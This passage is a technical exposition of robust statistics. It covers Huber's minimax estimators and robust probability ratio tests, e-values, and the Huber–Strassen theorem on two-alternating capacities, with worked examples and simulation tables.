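Heavier tails would not increase the Huber estimator's variance. A bad reading at 1,000 shifts the estimate as much as one at 2, so every symmetric H outside [−k, k] produces the same variance of 1.26. But for most of these distributions, another estimator would do better. If all the bad readings were at ±10 and the statistician knew it, the statistician could discard them and reach a variance of about 1.05, which exceeds 1 only because there are 5% fewer readings. The most damaging errors look enough like good readings that discarding them would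 mean losing good readings too. This agrees with Tukey's view that barely detectable departures from normality are the practical worry.

The shape of F₀ depends on which changes to the normal distribution the neighborhood allows. The Kolmogorov neighborhood also allows probability to be removed from the center, where the normal density peaks. According to the *Short course on robust statistics*, the least informative density then has three parts: a squared cosine near zero, a normal piece further out and exponential tails. The optimal ψ is again constant in the tails. Huber's solution of this form holds only for ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) solved the problem for larger values.

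Least information also governs what happens when the analyst estimates many parameters at once. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, studied linear regression with normally distributed predictors and m observations for each coefficient, where both the number of observations and the number of coefficients are large. With the best choice of k, the worst variance per coefficient is

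1/(I(F₀) − 1/m),

and it is infinite if m·I(F₀) is 1 or less. With five observations per coefficient and ε = 0.05 it is 1.68, not much above 1.26. With two it is 3.38, it rises to 5.84 at ε = 0.10, and it has no bound once ε reaches about 0.19. In simulations with 500 observations, 250 coefficients and bad errors at ±100, Donoho and Montanari found a standard error of 1.8 at 5% contamination and 38 at 18.75%. For a single location, by contrast, the worst asymptotic variance is finite at every ε below 1.

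### What happens without symmetry

Symmetric contamination adds noise but does not move the center. Real errors, however, are often one-sided. For example, a clerk who adds an extra zero to a positive reading always makes it larger. One-sided contamination shifts the estimate, and collecting more data does not remove the shift.

The sample median limits this bias best. Its worst case occurs when all the contamination lies on one side, and in a very large sample the median is then off by the b that solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which is

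b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.05, the median's worst bias b is 0.066. No estimator has a smaller worst bias, because the contamination neighborhoods of the normal models centered at 0 and 2b overlap. They share exactly one distribution, with density (1 − ε)φ(x) to the left of b and its mirror image to the right. Any estimate based on this distribution misses one of the two centers by at least b.

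The Huber estimator tuned for ε = 0.05 (k = 1.40) has a worst bias of 0.088, a third more than the median's 0.066. Whether this difference matters depends on the sample size. Under exact normality, the median's standard error is 1.253/√n, which equals its worst bias near n = 360. The standard error is about three times the worst bias with 36 readings and a tenth of it with 36,000. A rough combined measure adds the squared worst bias to the asymptotic variance divided by n, both calculated with all the contamination far out on one side. By this measure, the Huber estimator is better than the median up to about 140 readings and worse beyond that.

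Huber later explained that the 1964 paper assumed symmetry because, without it, a theory for infinitely large samples would always have recommended the median. With a fixed ε, the bias stays constant while the random error shrinks like 1/√n, but random error usually matters more at the sample sizes and contamination rates of practical interest. He still called the assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" because it "violates the very spirit of robustness". He defended it by arguing that one can find the best estimator under symmetry and then check that it remains nearly optimal when the contamination is lopsided.

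That check concerns the estimate, but the usual confidence interval can still fail badly. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, drew 10,000 normal samples for each of several sample sizes and contamination rates, with every bad reading equal to 4. They calculated the standard 95% interval around a Huber estimate with k = 1.345. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true value.

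| Contamination | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 67% | 39% |
| 20% | 82% | 45% | 8% | 0% |

As n grows, the intervals narrow around the wrong point. An analyst with 200 readings and 10% contamination would do better to use only 20 of the readings, even though the interval would be three times as long.

Fraiman and colleagues therefore allowed every contaminating distribution, symmetric or not, and looked for the estimator with the shortest guaranteed interval, using large-sample approximations to both bias and variance. The optimal ψ is practically indistinguishable from Huber's 1964 ψ, but k falls as the sample grows, so the estimator clips more. For 95% intervals at ε = 0.05, k is 1.16 for 20 readings, 0.84 for 100 and 0.55 for 500. The corresponding guaranteed margins of error are ±0.519, ±0.265 and ±0.157.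 The margin for 500 readings is nearly twice the ±0.088 that the mean would give if all 500 were exactly normal, and it cannot fall below ±0.066 however large the sample.

### The exact result for finite samples

The asymptotic theory assumes symmetry, but Huber thought it a more serious weakness that 1% contamination means something different in a sample of 10 than in a sample of 1,000. About 90% of samples of 10 contain no bad readings, while a sample of 1,000 contains about ten. In 1968 he published a solution that holds exactly at every sample size and allows asymmetric contamination.

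The change that made this possible was to ask for an interval instead of a point. The analyst fixes a margin a and reports the interval from T − a to T + a. The aim is to find the estimator with the smallest α for which

P(T < ξ − a) ≤ α and P(T > ξ + a) ≤ α

hold for every true value ξ and every distribution in the neighborhood. The interval then misses the true value with probability at most 2α. Since the criterion counts only how often T misses by more than a, bias and random error enter together, and the rare samples full of bad readings cannot make it infinite.

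The optimal T is again an M-estimator with Huber's ψ. Ruckdeschel and Kohl (2018), in *Computation of Finite Sample Risks of M-Estimators on Neighborhoods*, give the equation for k, which in the present notation is

e^(−2ak)Φ(a − k) − Φ(−a − k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The equation for k does not include the sample size, so for a given ε and a, more readings lower α but do not change the estimator. At ε = 0.05, k is 0.95 for a = 0.5, 0.66 for a = 0.2 and 0.29 for a = 0.1. The left side of the equation falls as k rises, so the smallest margin a with a solution is the one that gives k = 0. Setting k = 0 reduces the equation to Φ(a) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), whose solution is the worst bias of the median, 0.066 at ε = 0.05. An analyst who needs a margin close to that limit should use the median, since no estimator gives a useful guarantee for a margin below it.

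These exact values fit the large-sample ones fairly well. At n = 500, Fraiman and colleagues obtained a margin of 0.157 with k = 0.552, and Huber's equation gives k = 0.55 for that margin. At n = 20, they obtained a margin of 0.519 with k = 1.16, and Huber's equation gives k = 0.96. The criteria differ slightly, since Huber bounds the larger of the two error probabilities and Fraiman and colleagues bound the sum of the two.

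Huber worked out by hand the case of two readings with a = 1 and ε = 0.043, for which k = 1. Ruckdeschel and Kohl recalculated it and confirmed his result that the estimate has a probability of at most 0.140 of overshooting by more than 1, and likewise of undershooting by more than 1. For the mean of two exactly normal readings, each probability is 0.079.

With an even number of readings, the minimax estimator sometimes has to choose at random between two values. If the two readings are 0 and 10 and k = 1, each pulls with its full strength of 1 on any T between 1 and 9, so all these values solve the equation. The minimax rule reports 1 or 9 with equal probability. Always reporting the midpoint, 5, is not minimax, although the difference between the two rules vanishes quickly as n grows.

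The finite-sample theory also suggests how to interpret ε in large samples. If n grows while α and k stay fixed, both a and ε must shrink like 1/√n. Huber considers this sensible because standard tests of fit can barely detect departures of that size. Larger departures call for a better model, and robustness protects against the smaller ones that the analyst would miss. On this reading, ε depends on the sample size, unlike a fixed rate of clerical errors.

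The exact theory turns estimation into a test between two hypotheses, that the true value is −a or that it is +a. The test chooses between them by whether the estimate T is above or below zero, so its two errors are overshooting by more than a when the true value is −a and undershooting by more than a when it is +a. For a reading x, the likelihood ratio between normal distributions centered at +a and −a is e^(2ax). Limiting x to the range from −k to k keeps this ratio between e^(−2ak) and e^(2ak), and the resulting test has the smallest worst-case error between the two contaminated hypotheses.

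## Testing between two neighborhoods

Huber's exact intervals are based on a test published three years earlier, in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965). Because a single extreme observation can dominate a likelihood ratio test, Huber keeps each observation's factor within a fixed range. He proves that the resulting test has the best worst case when each hypothesis is only approximately true. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, date the start of robust testing as a field to this paper, although the idea spread only in the early 1970s, largely through engineers in communications and signal processing.

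### The problem

Let P₀ be the null hypothesis and P₁ the alternative, with probabilities (or densities) p₀(x) and p₁(x), and let r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x). For n independent observations, the likelihood ratio is the product r(x₁)···r(xₙ). A likelihood ratio test rejects P₀ when this product exceeds a threshold t, and rejects it with a suitably chosen probability when the product equals t.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that this is the best test between two exact hypotheses, has a short proof. Let α₀ and α₁ be a test's probabilities of rejecting P₀ under P₀ and P₁. This test rejects P₀ for the samples that are more than t times as probable under P₁ as under P₀, so no test has a larger α₁ − tα₀. A test with a larger α₁ and no larger α₀ would have a larger α₁ − tα₀, so no such test exists.

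Huber replaces P₀ and P₁ by their ε-contamination neighborhoods. A test then has two worst-case error probabilities: the largest probability of rejecting the null over the neighborhood of P₀, and the largest probability of keeping it over the neighborhood of P₁. The analyst can minimize the larger of the two, minimize a weighted sum of them, or minimize the second while keeping the first at or below a limit α. The same family of tests solves all three problems.

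The neighborhoods must not overlap. If some distribution Q belonged to both, rejecting and keeping the null would each be an error under Q. The probabilities of these two errors add up to 1, so no test could do better than a coin toss in the worst case. Contamination neighborhoods are disjoint exactly when the total-variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is greater than ε/(1 − ε).

### The least favorable pair

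To make the hypotheses hard to tell apart, nature contaminates the null with observations that favor the alternative, and the alternative with observations that favor the null. Huber's least favorable pair Q₀, Q₁ does this with two thresholds a < b:

- q₀(x) = (1 − ε)p₀(x) where r(x) < b, and (1 − ε)p₁(x)/b where r(x) ≥ b;
- q₁(x) = (1 − ε)p₁(x) where r(x) > a, and (1 − ε)a·p₀(x) where r(x) ≤ a.

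Each must have total probability 1, which fixes the thresholds:

Σ max{p₁(x)/b − p₀(x), 0} = ε/(1 − ε),

Σ max{a·p₀(x) − p₁(x), 0} = ε/(1 − ε),

with integrals in place of sums for continuous data. If a or b were 1, the left side would be the total-variation distance between P₀ and P₁, which is larger than ε/(1 − ε) when the neighborhoods are disjoint. It follows that a < 1 < b.

Both distributions belong to their neighborhoods. Where r(x) ≥ b, p₁(x)/b is at least p₀(x), so q₀ never falls below (1 − ε)p₀. In the same way, q₁ never falls below (1 − ε)p₁. Dividing q₁ by q₀ gives a where r(x) ≤ a, r(x) itself between the thresholds, and b where r(x) ≥ b. The likelihood ratio of the pair is therefore the original ratio clipped at a and b:

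s(x) = max{a, min{r(x), b}}.

### Why no other pair is worse

The proof compares how often s is large under different members of the neighborhoods. For any threshold t with a < t ≤ b, the event s ≥ t is the same as the event r ≥ t.

Under the null, contamination can raise the probability of this event to at most (1 − ε)P₀(s ≥ t) + ε, its upper probability. Q₀ reaches this bound because all its contamination lies where r ≥ b, inside the event. Under the alternative, contamination can lower the probability to at least (1 − ε)P₁(s ≥ t). Q₁ reaches that bound because all its contamination lies where r ≤ a, outside the event. For t ≤ a the event is certain under every distribution, and for t > b it is impossible. Hence, for every t,

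- Q(s ≥ t) ≤ Q₀(s ≥ t) for every Q in the neighborhood of P₀;
- Q(s ≥ t) ≥ Q₁(s ≥ t) for every Q in the neighborhood of P₁.

Large ratios are thus most likely under Q₀ among the null distributions and least likely under Q₁ among the alternatives. A test that rejects for large s therefore has its highest type I error probability under Q₀ and its highest type II error probability under Q₁.

No test that wrongly rejects with probability at most α throughout the null neighborhood has a lower worst-case probability of missing the alternative than the level-α likelihood ratio test between Q₀ and Q₁. Such a test wrongly rejects with probability at most α at Q₀, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma it misses the alternative at Q₁ at least as often as the likelihood ratio test, whose probability of a miss is highest at Q₁.

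### One pair for every sample size

The same pair works for n observations. Suppose the observations come independently from some Q in the null neighborhood. One can generate a value of s by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the u-quantile of s under Q. The u-quantile under Q₀ is at least as large, because s is at least as likely to exceed any given value under Q₀ as under Q. If the same n independent draws of u are used for both distributions, the product s(x₁)···s(xₙ) is therefore at least as large for Q₀ as for Q, so it exceeds any given threshold at least as often. The mirror-image argument covers Q₁.

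The equations for a and b contain neither the sample size n nor the significance level α, which affects only the threshold for the whole product. Because a and b do not depend on n, the equation for k in Huber's 1968 estimator does not contain it either. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), contamination and total variation neighborhoods allow minimax tests at every sample size, whereas formulations based on divergence measures guarantee them only in the limit of large samples. The Huber–Strassen theorem describes the sets for which a least favorable pair exists.

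### A worked example

Suppose an observation has three possible outcomes and ε = 0.05, so that ε/(1 − ε) = 0.0526. The total-variation distance between the hypotheses in the table is 0.3, which is greater than 0.0526, so the neighborhoods are disjoint. They would first touch at ε = 0.231.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P₀ | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| P₁ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
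| Original ratio | 0.5 | 1.504 | 100 |
| Q₀ | 0.57 | 0.37905 | 0.05095 |
| Q₁ | 0.335 | 0.57 | 0.095 |
| Clipped ratio | 0.588 | 1.504 | 1.865 |

To find b, suppose that only outcome 3 has a ratio above b. Then 0.1/b − 0.001 = 0.0526, which gives b = 1.865. Outcome 2 has a ratio of 1.504, which is below b, so the assumption holds. Only outcome 1 matters for a, and 0.6a − 0.3 = 0.0526 gives a = 0.588.

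The pair passes the membership check, since

Q₀ = 0.95·P₀ + 0.05·(0, 0, 1) and Q₁ = 0.95·P₁ + 0.05·(1, 0, 0).

In the worst case, all the contamination under the null falls on outcome 3, which most favors the alternative, and all the contamination under the alternative falls on outcome 1, which most favors the null.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the average logarithm under the alternative measures the expected evidence per observation. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the original hypotheses this average is

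0.3·ln 0.5 + 0.6·ln 1.504 + 0.1·ln 100 = 0.497 nats.

For the least favorable pair it is

0.335·ln 0.588 + 0.57·ln 1.504 + 0.095·ln 1.865 = 0.114 nats.

Most of the loss comes from outcome 3, whose contribution falls from 0.461 to 0.059. Even if the data follow P₁ exactly, the clipped ratio yields only 0.148 nats per observation. The loss from this protection is far larger than in estimating a location, where protection at the same ε raised the variance by about 5%. Nearly all the evidence in the example depends on one outcome being extremely rare under the null, and 5% contamination can make that false.

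In return, clipping greatly limits the errors that contamination can cause. Suppose the analyst takes 100 observations and rejects the null when the product exceeds 1. The unclipped test wrongly rejects in less than one in 10,000 samples if P₀ is exactly right, but in about 46% of samples under Q₀. The clipped test wrongly rejects in about 0.8% of samples under Q₀ and misses the alternative in about 0.7% under Q₁, and no other contamination of size 0.05 can make either error more frequent.

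### How much one surprising observation may count

In the unclipped test, one occurrence of outcome 3 outweighs six occurrences of outcome 1. In the clipped test, two occurrences of outcome 1 are enough to outweigh it. The new factor of 1.865 is the lowest probability that outcome 3 can have under the alternative, 0.095, divided by the highest that it can have under the null, 0.05095. In general, if H is the set of observations with r(x) ≥ b, then

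b = (1 − ε)P₁(H) / [(1 − ε)P₀(H) + ε].

The numerator is at most 1 − ε and the denominator at least ε, so no observation can contribute a factor greater than (1 − ε)/ε, whatever the hypotheses are. This limit is 19 at ε = 0.05 and 99 at ε = 0.01. Even an observation with probability zero under P₀ gets a finite factor, so an analyst who allows for 5% bad data can't treat any single observation as a refutation. For example, if outcome 3 had probability zero under P₀ and outcome 2 had probability 0.4, outcome 3 would contribute a factor of 1.9.

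The same is true of continuous data, as in the test between normal distributions with means 0 and 1. At ε = 0.05, the thresholds on the likelihood ratio are 0.39 and 2.59, so every reading above about 1.45 counts the same. Two readings of 0 are then enough to cancel a reading of 10, whereas it would take nineteen without the thresholds.

How much to limit an observation's influence depends on the kind of error the neighborhood allows. Huber also found the least favorable pair for total-variation neighborhoods, and Vallinayagam and colleagues added formulas for the subtractive neighborhood in 2026. In both cases, the pair's likelihood ratio is again a clipped version of the original. With ε = 0.05, these formulas give the following factors for the three outcomes.

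| Neighborhood | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Worst-case evidence (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (exact hypotheses) | 0.500 | 1.504 | 100 | 0.497 |
| Subtractive | 0.543 | 1.504 | 52.4 | 0.282 |
| Contamination | 0.588 | 1.504 | 1.865 | 0.114 |
| Total variation | 0.636 | 1.444 | 1.444 | 0.081 |

If the only fault is that some readings go missing, outcome 3 remains rare under the null and still counts for about 52, but it counts for less than 2 if false readings can appear. Total variation allows both false readings and the loss of genuine ones, so outcome 3 is no stronger as evidence than outcome 2.

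The thresholds also depend on ε, which the analyst may know only roughly. Vallinayagam and colleagues confirm that someone who knows only a range for ε should calibrate the test to the upper end. For some hypotheses, though, even a very slight overestimate of ε raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor. An underestimate can be worse. They construct hypotheses for which a test tuned to an ε slightly below the true value has error probabilities that add up to almost 1 in large samples, about the same as a coin toss.

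Clipping depends on an observation's likelihood ratio, not on whether it looks like an outlier. Fauß and colleagues point out that testing has no intrinsic notion of good and bad observations, and that an observation matters only insofar as it separates the hypotheses. An extreme observation that is equally improbable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and is not clipped. An observation with little weight in the test can still be informative. Huber remarked that a discordant minority might be "a prime source of information for improving the theoretical model". If outcome 3 made up 30% of a large sample, the clipped test would favor the alternative, but the analyst should notice that neither neighborhood allows such a high frequency; the alternative allows at most 14.5%.

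### E-values and tests that can stop at any time

Wald's sequential test keeps collecting observations until the product of ratios reaches a lower or upper threshold. Huber proved that Q₀ and Q₁ produce the largest error probabilities in this setting too. The expected number of observations is harder to control. In *Robust Sequential Testing*, Pham proved that the test based on Huber's pair is minimax for this number in the limit as the two hypotheses approach each other and the neighborhoods shrink at a suitable rate.

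Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen α. Saha and Ramdas give a rule based on e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose expectation is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the null that, if the null is true, makes no profit on average. If each e-value in a sequence has expectation at most 1 under the null given the earlier observations, then by Ville's inequality the probability that their running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α under the null. At α = 0.05, the analyst can therefore check the product after every observation and reject the null when it reaches 20.

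The clipped ratio s is an e-value for the whole null neighborhood. Large values of s are most likely under Q₀, so its expectation is largest there, and under Q₀ it equals

Σ q₀(x)·q₁(x)/q₀(x) = Σ q₁(x) = 1.

In the three-outcome example, the expectation of s is 0.954 under P₀ and 1 under Q₀. The unclipped ratio has expectation 5.95 under Q₀, so it loses the guarantee of Ville's inequality. The guarantee also fails if the analyst underestimates ε. With thresholds set for ε = 0.01 and true contamination of 0.05, the expectation of s can reach 1.32.

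Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the constant 1 is an e-value that never rejects anything. Saha and Ramdas therefore ask how fast the product grows when the alternative is true, and measure this by the expected logarithm of each factor. For the clipped ratio, the expected logarithm is smallest at Q₁, where it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(Q₁, Q₀) = Σ q₁(x)·ln[q₁(x)/q₀(x)],

the 0.114 nats of the example. No e-value E guarantees more. Since E must be valid under Q₀, the expectation of E·q₀/q₁ under Q₁ is at most 1. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the expected logarithm of E·q₀/q₁ is at most zero, and that of E is at most D(Q₁, Q₀). The least favorable pair therefore gives the fastest growth that any e-value can guarantee over the whole alternative neighborhood. Reaching 20 at 0.114 nats per observation takes roughly 26 observations,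 compared with 6 if both hypotheses were exact. The guarantee concerns the hardest alternative, and Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, construct a test that adapts to easier ones.

The test stays valid when contamination depends on earlier observations, because the next observation still has a distribution in the null neighborhood given those observations. The growth guarantee holds for the same reason, so each step still adds at least D(Q₁, Q₀) on average if the alternative is true.

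Saha and Ramdas extend the method to hypotheses that contain many distributions even before contamination. If those hypotheses have a least favorable pair, clipping that pair's ratio is enough. For example, when the null allows any normal mean from −0.5 to 0.5 and the alternative is a mean of 1, the pair has means 0.5 and 1. Otherwise, they estimate the alternative from earlier observations, match it with a suitable representative of the null, and clip the resulting ratio to lie between a and b. They then divide the clipped ratio by the sum of its largest expectation under the uncontaminated null and (b − a)ε. The added term is enough because a change of ε in total variation can shift the ratio's average by at most (b − a)ε. For this broader test, they prove optimal growth only as ε tends to zero, and under further assumptions.

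### What happens in simulations

In their main simulations, Saha and Ramdas tested a standard normal null against a normal alternative with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The bad readings came from a Cauchy distribution with center −1 and scale 10, which has such heavy tails that it has no mean. Each plotted curve averages ten runs.

With the null true and 1% contamination, the robust products did not grow, while the ordinary ones fluctuated wildly. The logarithm of the ordinary factor is x − 1/2, so it has the same Cauchy tails as x, and collecting more data does not average them out. In this design, the ordinary product has about a 6% probability of being above 1 at any given late time, and an analyst who monitors it indefinitely is certain to reject the true null eventually.

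With the alternative true, they used contamination rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The robust products grew steadily, and faster with less contamination. Using the sample median to estimate the alternative's mean made little difference to the growth. The ordinary products remained erratic even after averaging. At a rate of 0.1, the probability that the ordinary product has moved in the wrong direction at a given late time is about 41%.

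Huber's formulas give the expected growth rates of the clipped ratio in this design, in nats per reading. Without clipping, the rate on clean data would be 0.500.

| ε | Range of factors | Worst contamination | Cauchy contamination | Clean data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.10 to 10.1 | 0.484 | 0.486 | 0.487 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 to 4.85 | 0.415 | 0.430 | 0.435 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 to 1.87 | 0.140 | 0.197 | 0.225 |

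The Cauchy readings do less harm than the worst contamination because they fall on both sides, so some favor the alternative. The proof guarantees the 5% error rate. Ten simulated runs per curve are too few to check it, but they illustrate how differently the two products behave.

A further experiment used observations with 5, 10 and 15 coordinates at a contamination rate of 0.1. Every coordinate had mean 0 under the null and mean 1 under the alternative. The robust product grew faster in higher dimensions, as the ordinary theory predicts, because the uncontaminated rate is half the number of coordinates (2.5, 5 and 7.5 nats). But the guaranteed rate never exceeds (1 − 2ε)·ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.76 nats at ε = 0.1, however far apart the hypotheses are.

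## Two-alternating capacities and the Huber–Strassen theorem

Huber found the clipped pair for contamination neighborhoods partly by guesswork and then proved that it works. Eight years later, *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) reduced the question of when such a pair must exist to one inequality on upper probabilities. Volker Strassen had reached this inequality by another route. According to Augustin (1999), in *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, Strassen proved a special case for finite spaces in 1964 and saw a year later that the weaker inequality was enough.

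### Capacities and diminishing returns

A capacity is a function v that assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to the whole space, and never assigns an event a smaller number than any event it contains. Every probability distribution is a capacity, and so is every upper probability, but capacities need not be additive. With 5% contamination of a fair coin, heads and tails each have upper probability 0.525, and these add up to 1.05.

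Some capacities are not the upper probability of any set of distributions. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, gives an example with four outcomes in which v depends only on the size of the event: 0.2 for one outcome, 0.5 for two, and 1 for three or four. The limits on the single outcomes add up to only 0.8, so no distribution can satisfy them. Someone who sold one-dollar bets on all four outcomes at these prices would collect 80 cents and always pay out a dollar.

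A capacity is two-alternating if

v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. For a single distribution the two sides are equal. For the contamination neighborhood, v(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε when A is nonempty. If A and B overlap, the P terms balance and ε appears twice on each side, so the two sides are equal. If A and B are nonempty but disjoint, ε appears twice on the right and only once on the left, because v(∅) = 0, and the right side is larger by ε. If either event is empty, the two sides are equal again.

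The inequality amounts to diminishing returns. Let C be contained in D, and let E be an event disjoint from D. Setting A = C∪E and B = D turns the inequality into

v(D∪E) − v(D) ≤ v(C∪E) − v(C),

so E adds no more to the larger event than to the smaller one. In the three-outcome example of the previous section, outcome 3 has probability 0.001 under the null. With ε = 0.05, it adds 0.05095 to the upper probability of the empty set but only 0.00095 to that of outcome 2. Contamination has a fixed mass, and the upper probability of outcome 2 already counts all of it.

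The lower probability 1 − v(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is the complement of A, then satisfies the reverse inequality. Writers on imprecise probability call such a lower probability two-monotone, supermodular or convex.

Every upper probability of the form f(P(A)) with f concave and f(1) = 1 is two-alternating. Buja's *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem* (1986) gives a short proof. P(A) and P(B) lie between P(A∩B) and P(A∪B), and the two pairs have the same sum. Since f is concave, f(P(A)) + f(P(B)) is at least f(P(A∩B)) + f(P(A∪B)), which is the two-alternating inequality.

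### The Choquet integral

The average of a nonnegative quantity f under a distribution Q equals the area under the curve Q(f > s) as s runs from 0 upward. Replacing Q by a capacity gives the Choquet integral,

∫₀^∞ v(f > s) ds.

If a set of probability measures has upper probability v, every member Q satisfies Q(f > s) ≤ v(f > s) for all s, so the Choquet integral of f with respect to v is at least the upper expectation of f. The two are equal if a single member attains v(f > s) for every s, or if members come arbitrarily close to doing so.

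If v is two-alternating and the space is finite, one can write such a distribution down. List the outcomes x₁, x₂, … from the highest value of f to the lowest, and let

Q(xᵢ) = v({x₁, …, xᵢ}) − v({x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁}).

Then Q gives each event {x₁, …, xᵢ} its full upper probability. It also satisfies Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every other event A. By diminishing returns, adding an outcome in A to the earlier outcomes in A raises v at least as much as adding it to all the earlier outcomes, and summing over the outcomes in A gives the inequality.

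For contamination, this Q puts the whole mass ε on the outcome where f is largest. The integral becomes (1 − ε)E_P[f] + ε sup f, the formula derived earlier. The same integral appears in Choquet expected utility, a decision rule from economics, and in a version of Bayes' theorem for capacities.

### What the theorem states

Let v₀ and v₁ be the upper probabilities of the null and the alternative. The theorem has three conditions:

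- The observations lie in a Polish space (one that admits a complete metric and has a countable dense subset), such as a finite set or the real line.
- Both capacities are two-alternating. In addition, v(Aₙ) converges to v(A) when events Aₙ grow to A, and also when closed sets Aₙ shrink to A.
- Each hypothesis contains every distribution Q with Q(A) ≤ v(A) for all events A, where v is that hypothesis's capacity.

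Then there are a distribution Q₀ in the null, a distribution Q₁ in the alternative and a version π of their likelihood ratio q₁/q₀ such that, for every t,

Q₀(π > t) = v₀(π > t) and Q₁(π ≤ t) = v₁(π ≤ t).

The Neyman–Pearson tests between Q₀ and Q₁ are therefore minimax at every significance level and sample size, as with the clipped ratio. Fauß and colleagues stress that the pair depends only on the two sets, not on the losses assigned to the two types of error.

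The theorem also applies to sets of probability distributions that do not surround a nominal model. Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, use it for economic models that predict several possible outcomes without determining which will occur. In one example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. For some values of their potential profits, either firm could enter alone, and the theory does not determine which. The upper probability of an event A is the probability of drawing profits for which at least one predicted outcome lies in A. Adding outcomes to A adds only the profits not already counted, so the same addition raises the upper probability of a larger event by no more than that of a smaller event it contains.

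Kaido and Zhang compute the least favorable pair for one market with a convex program. For a series of markets, they prove that the pair is the product of the single-market pairs if the firms' potential profits are independent across markets. This holds even if an unknown rule for which firms enter makes the observed outcomes dependent. In their simulations, a test that assumed independent choices between the possible outcomes could reject a true null far too often.

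### How the proof works

Fix a weight t > 0 and look for the rejection region A that minimizes

t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ).

Here v₀(A) is the worst-case probability of wrongly rejecting the null, and v₁(Aᶜ) is the worst-case probability of missing the alternative. A larger t gives wrong rejections more weight, so the rejection region A should shrink as t grows, and two-alternation ensures that the regions can be chosen to do so.

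Suppose A minimizes the sum at weight s and B minimizes it at a larger weight t. Adding the two minimal sums and applying the inequality to v₀ and to v₁ gives

[s·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ)] + [t·v₀(B) + v₁(Bᶜ)] ≥ [s·v₀(A∪B) + v₁((A∪B)ᶜ)] + [t·v₀(A∩B) + v₁((A∩B)ᶜ)].

Neither bracket on the right can be below the minimum at its weight, so each must equal that minimum. A∩B can therefore replace B at weight t, and it lies inside A. This lets one choose a region A_t for each t so that the regions are nested. The ratio statistic π(x) is the value of t at which x drops out of these regions.

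The three-outcome example, with P₀ = (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), P₁ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and ε = 0.05, illustrates the construction. Comparing the sums for all eight possible regions gives the following result.

| Weight t | Best rejection region | v₀(A) | v₁(Aᶜ) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.588 | All outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| 0.588 to 1.504 | Outcomes 2 and 3 | 0.430 | 0.335 |
| 1.504 to 1.865 | Outcome 3 | 0.051 | 0.905 |
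| Above 1.865 | None | 0 | 1 |

Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 leave the region at 0.588, 1.504 and 1.865, which are the three values of the clipped ratio, so there is no need to guess the clipping in advance.

The pair consists of a null distribution Q₀ that attains v₀ on all the regions and an alternative distribution Q₁ that attains v₁ on all their complements. Because the regions are nested, the construction used for the Choquet integral yields both. In the example, Q₀ must give outcome 3 a probability of 0.05095 and outcomes 2 and 3 together 0.43, which leaves 0.57 for outcome 1. This is the same Q₀ as in the previous section, and Q₁ follows in the same way.

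If several outcomes leave the region at the same t, the ratio q₁/q₀ must be constant over that group, so Q₀ and Q₁ must divide the group's probability in the same proportions. Bronevich (2011), in *The Description of Least Favorable Pairs in Huber-Strassen Theory, Finite Case*, proves that suitable proportions exist. The capacity v₀ sets an upper limit on the share of each part of the group, and v₁ sets a lower limit. If the lower limit for some part were above the upper one, changing the region by that part would reduce a sum that is already minimal. Two-alternation then guarantees a distribution between the limits. Several such distributions may exist, giving several least favorable pairs, but all the pairs have the same likelihood ratio wherever they put any probability.

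### Two coins with an unknown link

Two fair coins are tossed, and the dependence between them is unknown. Their possible joint distributions over the outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT are all the mixtures of (½, 0, 0, ½), in which the coins always match, and (0, ½, ½, 0), in which they always differ.

Let A = {1, 2} be heads on the first coin and B = {1, 3} be heads on the second. Both have probability ½ under every member, so v(A) + v(B) = 1. If the coins always differ, at least one head is certain, so v(A∪B) = 1. If they always match, two heads have probability ½, so v(A∩B) = ½. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1.5, and the right side is 1.

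The Choquet integral fails for the same reason. The number of heads has expectation 1 under every member, but its Choquet integral is v(at least one head) + v(two heads) = 1.5, because the two terms take their worst cases from different distributions.

Suppose the null hypothesis is this set and the alternative is the single distribution P₁ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), under which each coin shows heads with probability 0.7. For a given weight t on wrong rejections, the least favorable null distribution is the member of the set for which the best test against P₁ has the largest weighted error.

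| Weight t | Least favorable null distribution |
|---:|---|
| 0.8 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 1.0 | (0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30) |
| 1.2 | (0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.33) |

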